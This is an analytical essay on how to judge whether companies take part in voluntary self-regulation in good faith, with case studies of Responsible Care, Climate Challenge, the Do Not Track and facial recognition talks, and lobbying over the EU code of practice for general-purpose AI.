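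The earlier version also criticises some of King and Lenox's data. For some years, they had estimated plant size using plants' own reports of the ratio of each year's output to the previous year's. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors make a real effect harder to detect, which is another reason not to treat King and Lenox's insignificant results as proof that membership made no difference.

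*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that the chemical industry at first resisted criticism of its programme but later accepted outside checks, which became compulsory in 2005.

### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found 304 at nearly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members had 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants, against 1.12 for other companies. But members also tended to run more hazardous plants, so their record should be compared with the number of accidents the same plants would have had outside the programme.

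To estimate this, the researchers again needed an instrument, and they used the share of a company's toxic releases that clean-air rules already required it to control. A company with a high share could meet Responsible Care's pollution code at little extra cost, so it was more likely to join. But the equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust does little to prevent an explosion. They estimated that members' plants had 1.32 accidents a year per 100 plants with the programme and would have had 4.31 without it, a reduction of about 69%.

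That estimate is rough. It is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. For accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the codes, the model predicts 6.70 a year per 100 plants without the programme. That cannot be right, because it predicts only 4.31 for accidents of every kind, which include those in the first group. Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Still, both methods suggest that membership prevented some accidents.

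Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to differences in what a company spends and gains by reducing each. Many accidents happen because senior managers neglect safety or fail to correct known faults. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign a yearly report and meet regularly with their peers, and it required plants to audit their own safety. These steps are cheap, and workers have good reason to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. A company with fewer accidents also faces fewer lawsuits and lower insurance costs.

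Cutting pollution often means buying equipment or redesigning a production process. Plants had to report some chemicals that the law did not limit, so a company could spend a lot on reducing them and get nothing in return.

Membership therefore seems to have changed companies' conduct where the change was also profitable. Promises within a single AI pledge can also differ in how much they benefit the company. A developer has its own reasons to protect its models from theft, as companies promised at the White House in 2023, but much less reason to keep a promise to hold back a profitable model. Keeping the first promise is only weak evidence that it will keep the second, and a single verdict on whether its participation is genuine would hide this difference.

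### What the industry gained

Companies also had an interest in preventing accidents at their competitors. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured this interest through share prices. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and compared how other chemical companies' shares moved over the next five days with what the wider market would have predicted.

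| Period | Typical loss to other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

After Bhopal, investors treated an accident at one company as bad news for the others, but they largely stopped after 1989. Barnett and King tested whether this was because memories of Bhopal had faded and found no significant effect of the time that had passed, although a gradual change is hard to distinguish from one that began with the programme.

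The improvement came mainly when the accident happened at a member's plant. Barnett and King think openness was the reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours and explained their risks to local officials, so an accident revealed less new information. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." The association also spent millions on advertising. Share prices cannot show how much of the improvement came from safer plants and how much from better publicity.

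The programme protected companies outside it just as well as members, so a company could benefit without joining if enough others joined. This helps to explain why large companies, which had the most to lose if the industry's reputation suffered, were more likely to take part, while many small ones let them bear the cost.

It also shows that investors did not treat membership as a sign of a better company. According to Barnett and King, that would have required the difference in cost that Spence described, a compliance check by someone credible, usually an outside auditor, and a way for outsiders to reward or punish individual companies. In its first decade, Responsible Care neither kept poor performers out nor required an outside check. It could improve the whole industry's reputation without giving anyone a way to tell its members apart.

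### Early and late joiners among power companies

Nearly all the first participants in Responsible Care joined at the same time, so the programme offers little evidence on whether early joiners differ from late ones. King and Lenox found that the companies that joined after 1990 were much like those already in it. A programme for electricity companies provides a better test.

In 1993 President Clinton promised to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. His administration was considering a system of tradable emission credits, under which companies that exceeded a limit would have to buy credits from companies that stayed below it. Power companies were among the largest emitters and feared the cost. Their trade associations negotiated an alternative, Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy. Under this programme, each company would set its own target for 2000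 and report its progress every year.

Both sides were open about the programme's purpose. The president of the main association, the Edison Electric Institute, praised the voluntary approach and said the industry would keep opposing government mandates. The department said on its website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Companies faced no penalty for missing their targets and could leave at any time.

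Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, followed 132 large power companies to the end of the programme. They counted companies that signed at the official launch in March 1995 as early joiners and those that signed afterwards as late joiners.

| Group | Companies | Position before joining | Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
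| Early joiners | 62 | Most political pressure and most investment in air pollution controls | Significantly lower than non-participants |
| Late joiners | 21 | Pressure similar to non-participants; least investment in controls | No significant difference from non-participants |
| Non-participants | 49 | Less pressure than early joiners | Used as the baseline |

When Delmas and Montes-Sancho grouped early and late joiners together, they found no significant difference between participants and non-participants. An official who looked only at the programme's average would have concluded that it achieved nothing and missed the companies that appear to have acted. An earlier study by Welch and colleagues also found no overall effect, but it covered only the programme's first two years and the 50 largest companies east of the Rocky Mountains.

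The study's finding that early joiners did better is more believable than its estimate of how much better, which is probably too high. The study estimates that an average company that joined early would have cut its emissions from 0.69 to 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour between 1996 and 2000. A typical power company could hardly achieve this cut of about 70% without replacing most of its coal plants. The analysis also did not account for each company's emission rate before the programme began, so some of the gap may already have existed.

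The evidence against the late joiners has weaknesses too. Only 21 companies joined late, and more than half of their agreements date from 1997 or 1998, which left little time to change how a company generated power before the programme ended in 2000. They had also invested less beforehand, so the same reduction may have required bigger changes. Some may have signed in good faith and failed to deliver.

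Others probably signed to avoid criticism. Nine months after Climate Challenge launched, a campaigning group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Any company that read the list could see that staying out was becoming risky, while signing cost almost nothing. By October 1996, the Department of Energy was announcing that participants had promised nearly half of the cuts the United States had pledged internationally. A company that joined after that could expect the programme to look successful without its help.

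Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the early joiners tolerated companies that shared the credit without doing the work because the programme needed many members. If a prominent early joiner had left in protest, the programme might have collapsed, and it was helping to prevent a law. A company's silence about other members' failures is therefore poor evidence that it approves of them.

### Why early entry says little about motive

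Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that the factors predicting early entry were mostly forms of pressure, so joining early does not necessarily show that a company cared more about the climate. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and to spend more on dealings with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the Edison Electric Institute and to be among the four largest sellers of electricity in their state. The number of local members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, made no significant difference, which suggests that companies were responding more to the threat of legislation than to public opinion.

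These companies had the most to lose from a new law, so they had the strongest incentive to show that it was unnecessary. They also had to act early, because a law is easier to prevent before the issue becomes prominent.

Some companies had a second incentive to join because they had already spent money on cutting emissions. The Department of Energy had suggested that reductions under the programme might count as credits if a trading system ever became law. A company that had begun to cut its emissions could record those cuts by joining at once. If it waited, it might have to start again from its new, lower level. Such a company could also support the programme out of self-interest, hoping that it would push competitors into spending as much.

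Suppose, to use invented figures, that 75% of genuine companies join a programme early and that the threat of a law leads 70% of strategic ones to do the same. Genuine companies are then only 1.07 times as likely as strategic ones to join early, so an observer who gave a company a 50% chance of being genuine should raise that to about 52% after it joins early. If the threat had been weaker and only 25% of strategic companies had joined early, the probability would rise to 75%.

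Early entry is therefore stronger evidence of genuine participation when a company had little strategic reason to join early, either because no law was likely yet or because it had no earlier investments to get credit for. The seven AI companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023 do not fit this description well, since they included some of the most visible developers and governments were then deciding whether to regulate them.

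Early entry was more useful for predicting conduct. The companies that joined Climate Challenge at the start seem to have done more than those that joined later, whatever their reasons. Pressure may even have caused this, since regulators and campaigners were watching the early joiners most closely and could have noticed if they did nothing. If so, their good conduct would have lasted only as long as the attention did.

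The early joiners had also spent more than a year helping to negotiate the programme's rules, which set no limit on emissions, imposed no penalties and let any company leave at will. A company can reduce its own emissions and still prefer an agreement that cannot force it to, so an observer should look at the terms it asked for as well as when it signed.

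## Delay inside a negotiation: the Do Not Track talks

A company that helps negotiate rules, as the early joiners of Climate Challenge did, can influence how long the talks last as well as what they produce. Delay may suit the company as much as a weak text, since it can carry on as before until the others agree. The Do Not Track talks at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) left a public record of minutes, drafts and emails, but it is still hard to tell from that record who was stalling and who simply disagreed.

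### A signal without an agreed meaning

When someone switches on Do Not Track, the browser attaches a short message, DNT:1, to each request it sends to a website. A site that receives the message can stop tracking the user or ignore it, because the message doesn't block anything.

The difficulty was deciding how a site should respond to a Do Not Track signal. An advertising company with ads on thousands of sites can store a unique identifier in a user's browser and use it to record which pages that person reads on those sites. Advertisers mostly took Do Not Track to mean that they should stop using this record to choose ads. Consumer groups and the FTC thought companies should stop collecting most of it. Under the advertisers' interpretation, a company could comply and still keep the full record. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that took part in the talks,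 called that interpretation "Pretend Not To Track".

### The talks from 2011 to 2019

The working group first met in September 2011. By November it included people from 15 member organisations, according to infoDOCKET's *W3C Announces First Draft of Standard for Online Privacy* (2011). The advertising industry seemed willing to cooperate. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of trade associations, said it would add browser signals to its own opt-out tools and expected to finish within nine months. The working group's chairs described this announcement in W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013).

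In June 2012 the group agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default. Microsoft had just announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send it by default, and the company went ahead. AdExchanger's *Do-Not-Track On by Default?* reports that the DAA responded by telling its members they need not honour signals "fixed by the browser manufacturers".

The Do Not Track group planned to have a nearly final text by January 2012. It moved that deadline to April, then June, then October 2012, and then to July 2013. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher, listed these dates in an email printed in AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocates Reach For Cyanide Pill On ‘Do Not Track’ Process*. He counted 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails, and proposed closing the group if it missed the July deadline too.

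Peter Swire, a law professor who had become co-chair in November 2012, circulated a single draft on 10 June 2013. The DAA and its allies submitted a rival version on 26 June. The law firm Perkins Coie (2013) explained that companies following the DAA's version would have stopped keeping the exact addresses of pages a user had visited, but could have continued recording the user's presumed interests, such as travel. Users who wanted to avoid targeted ads would still have needed the industry's existing opt-out tool. Mozilla, Apple and privacy advocates objected. In mid-July the chairs rejected the proposal as "less protective of privacy and user choice than their earlier initiatives", and Computerworld's *W3C rejects ad industry attempt to hijack do-not-track specs* reports that they refused to revisit the question.

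The DAA left on 17 September 2013 and announced its own forum on browser signals. The working group continued without it. By Tene and Hughes's count, the group had held 105 teleconferences by March 2014, typically 90 minutes long, and listed 99 participants from 42 organisations.

The group eventually agreed on a definition of "tracking", after more than two years without one. W3C's final text, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), defines it as collecting data about a user's activity across different contexts and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context where it arose. But too few companies had adopted the standard, and the group shelved it in January 2019. An earlier W3C privacy standard, P3P, had also failed. After almost a decade of work, only one major browser adopted it, and thousands of websites posted bogus privacy policies to get around it.

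### Rules that made delay cheap

W3C groups decide by consensus, which the consortium distinguishes from unanimity, but nobody had specified whose agreement the Do Not Track group needed. At the workshop that led to the group's creation, participants hummed to show which definition of tracking they preferred. Later they voted online. Mayer told Tene and Hughes that the early chairs wanted agreement from three camps: companies that tracked users, browser makers, and advocates for users. But he said the rules changed depending on when and whom one asked.

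A large group can fail to reach full agreement even if nobody is obstructing it. Suppose each organisation has a 95% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 46% with 15 organisations and 12% with 42. The W3C did not require unanimity, but a company that doesn't know how many objections would block a text has good reason to keep objecting.

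The chairs could do little about this because they had no power to impose a compromise. At first they acted mainly as facilitators, and when Swire tried to do more, people in both camps questioned his authority. The chairs could break a deadlock only by inviting objections to each option and choosing the one that drew the weaker objections, which is how they rejected the DAA's proposal.

The DAA's exit letter, reproduced in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3*, accused Swire of abandoning long-accepted procedure. That charge looks weak, because the group had used the same method in September 2012, before he arrived. The complaint that nobody knew what consensus meant is harder to dismiss, because Mayer had made it too ("This is not process: this is the absence of process"), although he wanted much stricter privacy rules than the DAA did.

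Participants were still confused even about which document they were discussing. On a call on 3 July, one complained of "whiplash" and asked whether the group was working from the old text, the June draft or the DAA's version (minutes, W3C 2013).

### Reopening settled issues

Mayer said it was "trivial" to raise again an issue that people had discussed for years. An observer can use the group's public list of issues to track when the group closed each issue, who asked to reopen it, and whether that person brought any new facts.

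The list had grown to 242 issues by early 2014, but that total is misleading because it includes repeats. At least 17 of the issues concerned one distinction, between the site a user has chosen to visit and other companies that collect data there. Some of the repetition came from poor record-keeping, and some from new participants who had missed the earlier arguments. The trade associations themselves complained that they had to "continually raise and re-raise" issues, and asked the W3C for clear criteria for reopening them.

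A better measure might be how a participant responds after the group has checked a factual claim. Advertisers said they needed to keep detailed records for a year to prove they had delivered the ads clients paid for. The group invited the president of the council that sets this requirement, who said the council had waived it when companies asked on privacy grounds. A company could still reasonably doubt that everyone would get a waiver. But if it only repeated that it had to keep the data for a year, it would more likely be stalling.

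Some proposals are hard to explain as anything but obstruction or an extreme opening bid. EFF reported that in October 2012 a vice-president of the Direct Marketing Association proposed exempting "marketing" from Do Not Track. Roy Fielding, a scientist at Adobe, replied that data collection for targeted marketing was exactly what the user was trying to turn off. He told her that raising issues she knew the group would not adopt was no way to contribute. Adobe was a company with an interest in the outcome, so his rebuke is more persuasive than the same complaint from a campaigner.

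### Filling the room

A large company paid more than $68,000 in fees to take part, and a small company or large non-profit paid $7,900. The DAA attended, as did four of its member associations and several companies that belonged to them. Mayer thought the advertising groups had packed the room to make it very hard to reach any agreement they disliked.

An observer can count how many participants belong to the same association and check whether they ever vote differently. Those who always vote together are in effect one participant. Extra allies would add nothing under a strict unanimity rule, because one objector could already block a decision. They matter more when a chair has to judge how widespread objections are, and most when the group counts votes. In September 2013 the trade associations proposed deciding issues by a vote of W3C members only. That would have shut out the seven "invited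 experts" who paid no fee, three of whom were privacy advocates. The associations argued that members are the ones who implement standards, which is a fair argument, but the change would also have favoured the side that could afford more members.

More people could also have joined the talks for innocent reasons. Companies tend to send people once they realise that a standard could hurt their business, and the trade associations complained that too few of the companies most affected were represented. As the stakes rose, lawyers and lobbyists gradually replaced engineers.

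The companies also disagreed with one another. Alan Chapell, a consultant to advertising companies, worried that the draft favoured large companies such as Google and Apple, which deal directly with consumers and could keep using data from their own services. Some industry participants told Tene and Hughes that they were more concerned about rivals gaining an advantage than about the privacy advocates. An observer who counted every company's objection as industry delay would have missed this rivalry.

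### Rejecting drafts without offering text

An obstructive participant can reject every draft without ever saying what it would accept. To detect this, an observer can record how many of a company's objections come with replacement wording.

The DAA would have passed this test. Its allies submitted a complete marked-up version of the June draft, which W3C (2013) published. Swire wrote that the group spent far more time on this proposal than on any other, and that consumer advocates had complained about how much attention the DAA was getting.

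But the industry's offers were moving further from the other side's. Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, one of the DAA's member associations, told the group in July 2013 that the industry had once been prepared to treat the signal as an opt-out. By then it was offering only tighter rules on how companies stored data. Its opponents had made at least one real concession. In June 2012, EFF, Mozilla and Stanford researchers proposed letting companies target ads at groups of at least 1,024 people, provided the companies could not identify individual users. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but refused to give up unique identifiers. Comparing each side's offers over time shows whether the two sides are getting closer, which a count of drafts cannot show.

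Zaneis had a serious explanation for the retreat. His members were already receiving the signal from 20–25% of users and expected the share to approach 50%. Shane Wiley of Yahoo pointed out that Mozilla had needed only 13 lines of code to send it, so antivirus programs and routers could add it without the user's knowledge. The group had spent much of a meeting in May looking for a way to confirm that users had chosen the signal themselves, and many participants doubted that one existed. According to PPC Land's *Explaining DNT*, a company buying ad space still cannot reliably tell what produced the signal. The DAA had offered to honour a choice that it expected few people to make, and honouring a default would have cost its members far more.

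Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed, on both sides, said Microsoft's default had badly damaged the talks, and one participant thought the company had chosen it to gain an advantage over Google.

### Leaving after losing, and moving to another forum

The DAA left two months after the chairs rejected its proposal. A member's complaint about procedure is more likely to be an excuse if it first appears after a defeat, so an observer should compare the two dates. The DAA had complained in writing in October 2012, nine months before it lost, that the W3C was suited to technical questions rather than public policy. Tene and Hughes made much the same criticism.

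Some privacy advocates wanted to leave too, and Mayer had resigned before the DAA did. Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates, Online Advertisers Want Online Tracking Talks To End* reports that advertising associations and privacy advocates both voted to disband the group in an October 2013 poll on its future. The option lost, 20 votes to 22. Microsoft wanted to continue. EFF considered a weak standard worse than none, because users would think they were protected and the industry could tell legislators it had solved the problem.

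Staying in a negotiation is as ambiguous as leaving it. Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group* reports that some of the DAA's member associations remained in the group after the DAA left. The Direct Marketing Association said it would stay to ensure that someone represented its members' interests. Representing those interests could mean helping to write a standard or blocking one.

When a company moves to another forum, an observer can ask who sets the rules there and what it has produced after a year or two. Inside Privacy (2013) reported that the DAA's new forum would first meet on 10 October to examine how browser signals could protect privacy. Years later, according to MediaPost's *DAA Revamps Behavioral Targeting Opt-Out Mechanism*, the industry's main opt-out still relied on cookies, as it had since 2010, so users who deleted their cookies could delete their opt-outs as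 well. The DAA eventually moved to a browser extension, well after the nine months it had promised in 2012.

Moving to another forum can be an honest response to failed talks, and advocates did it too. In AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With Do Not Track*, Mayer said consumers now had the leverage because browsers could block tracking themselves. He had written a proposal for Firefox to do so.

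A company that wanted Do Not Track to work could honor the signal without waiting for any forum. Perkins Coie noted that Twitter had already chosen to treat the signal as a request not to collect data. Acting alone is better evidence of good faith than attending many calls, though how much it reveals about Twitter depends on how much money Twitter gave up.

### The facial recognition talks

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that had run the talks on mobile apps, began talks on a voluntary code for facial recognition in February 2014. After 16 months, nine privacy and consumer advocates walked out together.

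EFF's *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (2015) says that, at a minimum, people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies identifying them by name. The advocates could not get agreement even on that, and industry representatives could not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need consent.

Asking for the weakest rule a participant would accept is a better test than counting months, because a participant who objects only to the details should be able to accept some rule. But those who refused mostly spoke for trade associations, which may have to defend the position of their least willing member. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, one of those who left, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that the associations' position was less protective than the practice of companies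 they represented. He said Microsoft and Google had accepted privacy choices that the associations were resisting. A company can therefore behave well while its association obstructs on its behalf, or it can disagree with its association and say nothing.

Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an e-commerce trade group, saw more progress. He said that the talks were reaching the point where people could start writing, and that any such standard would limit business to some extent.

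The remaining participants finished a text in June 2016, which Hunton Privacy Blog's *NTIA Releases Facial Recognition Technology Best Practices* (2016) described as a consensus. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* nine times "encourages" companies to do something, but never requires them to get consent before identifying anyone. It excludes security uses, such as spotting shoplifters. One footnote refers to "personal wellness data", which is unrelated to faces and looks like a leftover from another code. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) said the recommendations offered individuals no real protection.

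The walkout removed the people most likely to object, so the group could finish quickly. Speed is therefore no better than delay as a guide to whether companies are taking part in good faith. The advocates might have won a few stronger clauses by staying, but they would also have appeared to endorse the result.

### How California made opt-out signals binding

Tene and Hughes recommended holding such talks under the threat of formal rules, to reduce the incentive to stall. Suppose a standard would cost an advertising company 2 units a month and attending the talks costs it 0.1. The company saves 1.9 each month without agreement, so it has no reason to settle. Now suppose a law costing it 3 a month will take effect on a fixed date unless the group agrees first. Settling before that date saves the company 1 a month from then on, though it may still wait until the last week.

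The talks provide some support for this, because outside pressure moved both sides more than discussion did. Mayer recalled that advertisers hinted at concessions when browser makers seemed likely to block their tracking, and that advocates made concessions when Microsoft's default setting threatened to end the negotiation.

A 2013 California law requires websites to state how they respond to Do Not Track signals but lets them ignore the signals. Since August 2020, regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act have required covered companies to treat a qualifying browser signal as a valid request not to sell the user's personal information. The state has since extended this opt-out right to cover the sharing of data for targeted advertising. The usual signal is Global Privacy Control, a successor to Do Not Track that publishers, browser makers and privacy groups launched in 2020.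 In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle the state attorney general's claims that it had, among other things, ignored such signals.

These rules are narrower than what many advocates sought at the W3C, because a company can still collect data from visitors to its own site. But California has settled what the signal means and can punish companies that ignore it. Its Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, requires browser makers to offer users, from 1 January 2027, a setting that sends an opt-out signal.

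## Dilution of the text: comparing drafts of the EU code for AI models

The Do Not Track talks ran for years, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI took about nine months to draft. A company gains little by stalling when drafters have a deadline, but it can still try to weaken the text. An observer can look for this dilution by comparing each provision across drafts and checking which companies asked for the changes.

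### What the code does and who wrote it

The AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI, but it gives little detail about how. Legislators added general-purpose models late in the process, which left those provisions "relatively underspecified", as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. The code supplies the missing detail. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but a weak code could still weaken the law in practice by showing everyone what the regulator is prepared to accept.

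A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the text is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

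Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code. The European Commission's first draft describes four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than 1,000 participants contributed, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

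Participants could answer a survey and comment in working group meetings. The companies that make the models also had their own workshops. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) both list these "provider workshops" beside the other two channels.

Separate workshops are reasonable in one respect. The experts who drafted the safety and security chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules, according to their statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Those companies know best what a test costs and how long it takes. But if one of them says in a closed workshop that a test is impossible, an academic who has run it is not there to disagree.

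### What Microsoft asked for and what the final text contains

Germany's lobbying register publishes papers that companies send to government ministries. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) shows that Microsoft sent the economics ministry six papers between December 2024 and June 2025. They include *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (February 2025) and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (April 2025). The table tracks four requests from these two papers.

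| Provision | Earlier draft | Microsoft's request | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation of models | Compulsory (third draft) | Make it optional | Compulsory, with two exemptions |
| Harmful manipulation | On the list of risks that companies must assess (third draft) | Move it to a list of factors to consider | Still a risk that companies must address |
| Reviews of a company's safety framework | Every six months (second draft) | Report only when a major change in risk requires it | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of a problem |
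| Near misses | Companies record and report them (third draft) | Report only confirmed serious incidents | Companies report serious incidents and consider near misses when assessing risk |

External evaluation was the most disputed of these. The *Position Statement* (2025) from interface, a European think tank that wanted strict outside checks, called the question "fiercely contested". DOT Europe, a lobby group for internet companies, complained to Euronews (2025) that the third draft still required outside assessment before and after release, although the Act did not. Microsoft made the same legal argument and added that few people were qualified to do the assessments.

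The drafters kept the duty of outside evaluation in the final code, under which signatories "will ensure" that independent evaluators test their models (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the two exemptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

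In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, the speaker called the first exemption "pretty broad ranging" and gave the example of a company releasing a large model and two smaller ones together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it may not have to fully assess all three. That seems sensible for a smaller version of the same model, but less so if a company stretches "comparably safe" to cover a model with new abilities.

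Single words changed too. The second draft promised outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, and Microsoft objected that this went far beyond normal practice. The final text promises "adequate" access. Its examples include access to the model's internal activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards, which is more than many evaluators get, so the change is less of a retreat than it sounds.

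The largest cut to the list of risks came before Microsoft's April paper. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, objected that the third draft had moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text partly reverses this change by requiring companies to look for systemic risks besides the ones it names, but each company judges which of these other risks its own model poses.

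Observers should check what conditions are attached to a duty, because public reporting can omit them. AI Frontiers says that companies "must publish" summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they should do so "when needed to reduce risks", and not at all for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". A company that thinks publication would not reduce any risk could therefore publish nothing.

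At least one company opposed weakening the code. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, criticised the third draft for reducing transparency. Its position may be self-interested, since its users benefit when other developers disclose more, but it still pushed for a stronger text.

### Scoring a company's requests

To compare companies, an observer can list every change each one asked for and mark it as strengthening, weakening or clarifying. A request is strengthening if companies following the new wording would have to behave more safely than under the old one, and weakening if they could behave less safely. A clarifying request changes neither. The net score is

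net score = (strengthening requests − weakening requests) / all requests

It runs from −1, if every request would weaken the text, to +1, if every request would strengthen it.

Suppose firm A makes 20 requests, of which 3 would strengthen the text, 12 would weaken it and 5 would clarify it. Its score is (3 − 12) / 20, or −0.45. Firm B also makes 20 requests, of which 6 would strengthen the text, 4 would weaken it and 10 would clarify it, so it scores +0.10 and looks like the better participant.

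But the simple count gives a request to abolish outside evaluation the same weight as a request for a shorter form. Suppose firm A's weakening requests all concern paperwork, while its strengthening requests would give evaluators much better access to models. One of firm B's weakening requests would make outside evaluation optional, and all its other requests are minor. An observer might give each of firm A's access requests a weight of 5, firm B's request to make evaluation optional a weight of 10, and every other request a weight of 1.

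| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening, weighted | 3 × 5 = 15 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Weakening, weighted | 12 × 1 = 12 | 10 + 3 × 1 = 13 |
| Clarifying, weighted | 5 | 10 |
| Simple score | −0.45 | +0.10 |
| Weighted score | 3 / 32 = +0.09 | −7 / 29 = −0.24 |

Applying the weights reverses the order of the two firms. Since an observer could choose weights to reach almost any result, it is better to fix them before reading the requests. Two people should then mark the requests separately, without knowing which company made them, and compare their answers.

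The score for Microsoft's April paper depends heavily on the coder's judgement. The paper makes ten requests about the rules for the most advanced models, and none would strengthen them. One asks the drafters to simplify the text, which is a neutral clarification. Another asks them to drop the requirement that staff who test models hold formal qualifications, such as a doctorate. Microsoft argued that this requirement would exclude capable people, so a coder could reasonably call the request neutral too. The other eight seem to weaken the rules, which gives a score of −0.80. However, Microsoft argued that other parts of the Act already cover the subjects of three of those eight. A coder who agreed would mark these three as clarifying, which would raise the score to −0.50.

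Neither figure proves bad faith. Companies write to drafters mostly about what they dislike, so almost any company subject to a rule will score negative. Microsoft also gave safety reasons for some of its requests, for example that six-monthly reports would take engineers away from safety work. The score is more useful for comparing Microsoft with other companies that commented on the same draft. Google's entry in the register, Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), lists six submissions that could be used for this comparison, one of them 102 pages long.

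The papers in the register went to a German ministry, and a company may have told the drafters something different. A company that knows observers are counting its requests can also pad its list with strengthening requests that place no burden on it. Weighting corrects for some of the padding, but not for requests that a company makes only in private.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Microsoft's April paper suggested encouraging outside assessment when a model poses additional risks compared with existing models and the company can find qualified assessors. The two exemptions in the final text are close to the reverse of those conditions. The similarity could suggest that Microsoft wrote the exemptions, but it doesn't prove it.

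But neither exemption reflects the third condition in Microsoft's paper, that the company lacks the expertise to assess the risks itself. The drafters could also have thought of both exemptions themselves, since it makes little sense to retest a nearly identical model or to require evaluators nobody can find.

Other parties also wanted a lighter text. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve industry associations called the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome. The US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. If the drafters eased the reporting duties, an observer cannot tell which of these parties persuaded them.

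Drafters can also cut more than a company requests. The second draft included key performance indicators for checking whether a company had carried out each measure. In its February paper on that draft, Microsoft asked for simpler indicators that focused on outcomes, but the third draft removed them.

A rejected request does not prove that a company had no influence. A company that wants yearly reviews might ask for no reviews at all, expecting the drafters to compromise. It could also have influenced the first draft, which has no earlier version to compare it with.

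A company is more likely to have influenced a change if the change appears soon after the company asks for it, copies the company's wording, and goes against what most other participants said. Even then, the drafters may have found the company's argument convincing, which is what consultation is meant to allow.

### The charge that industry weakened the code

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of weakening the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* sets out the case. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes the claim that these companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the process and shared the complaint, reports in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025)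 that the investigation behind the accusation relied on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI as the companies with privileged access.

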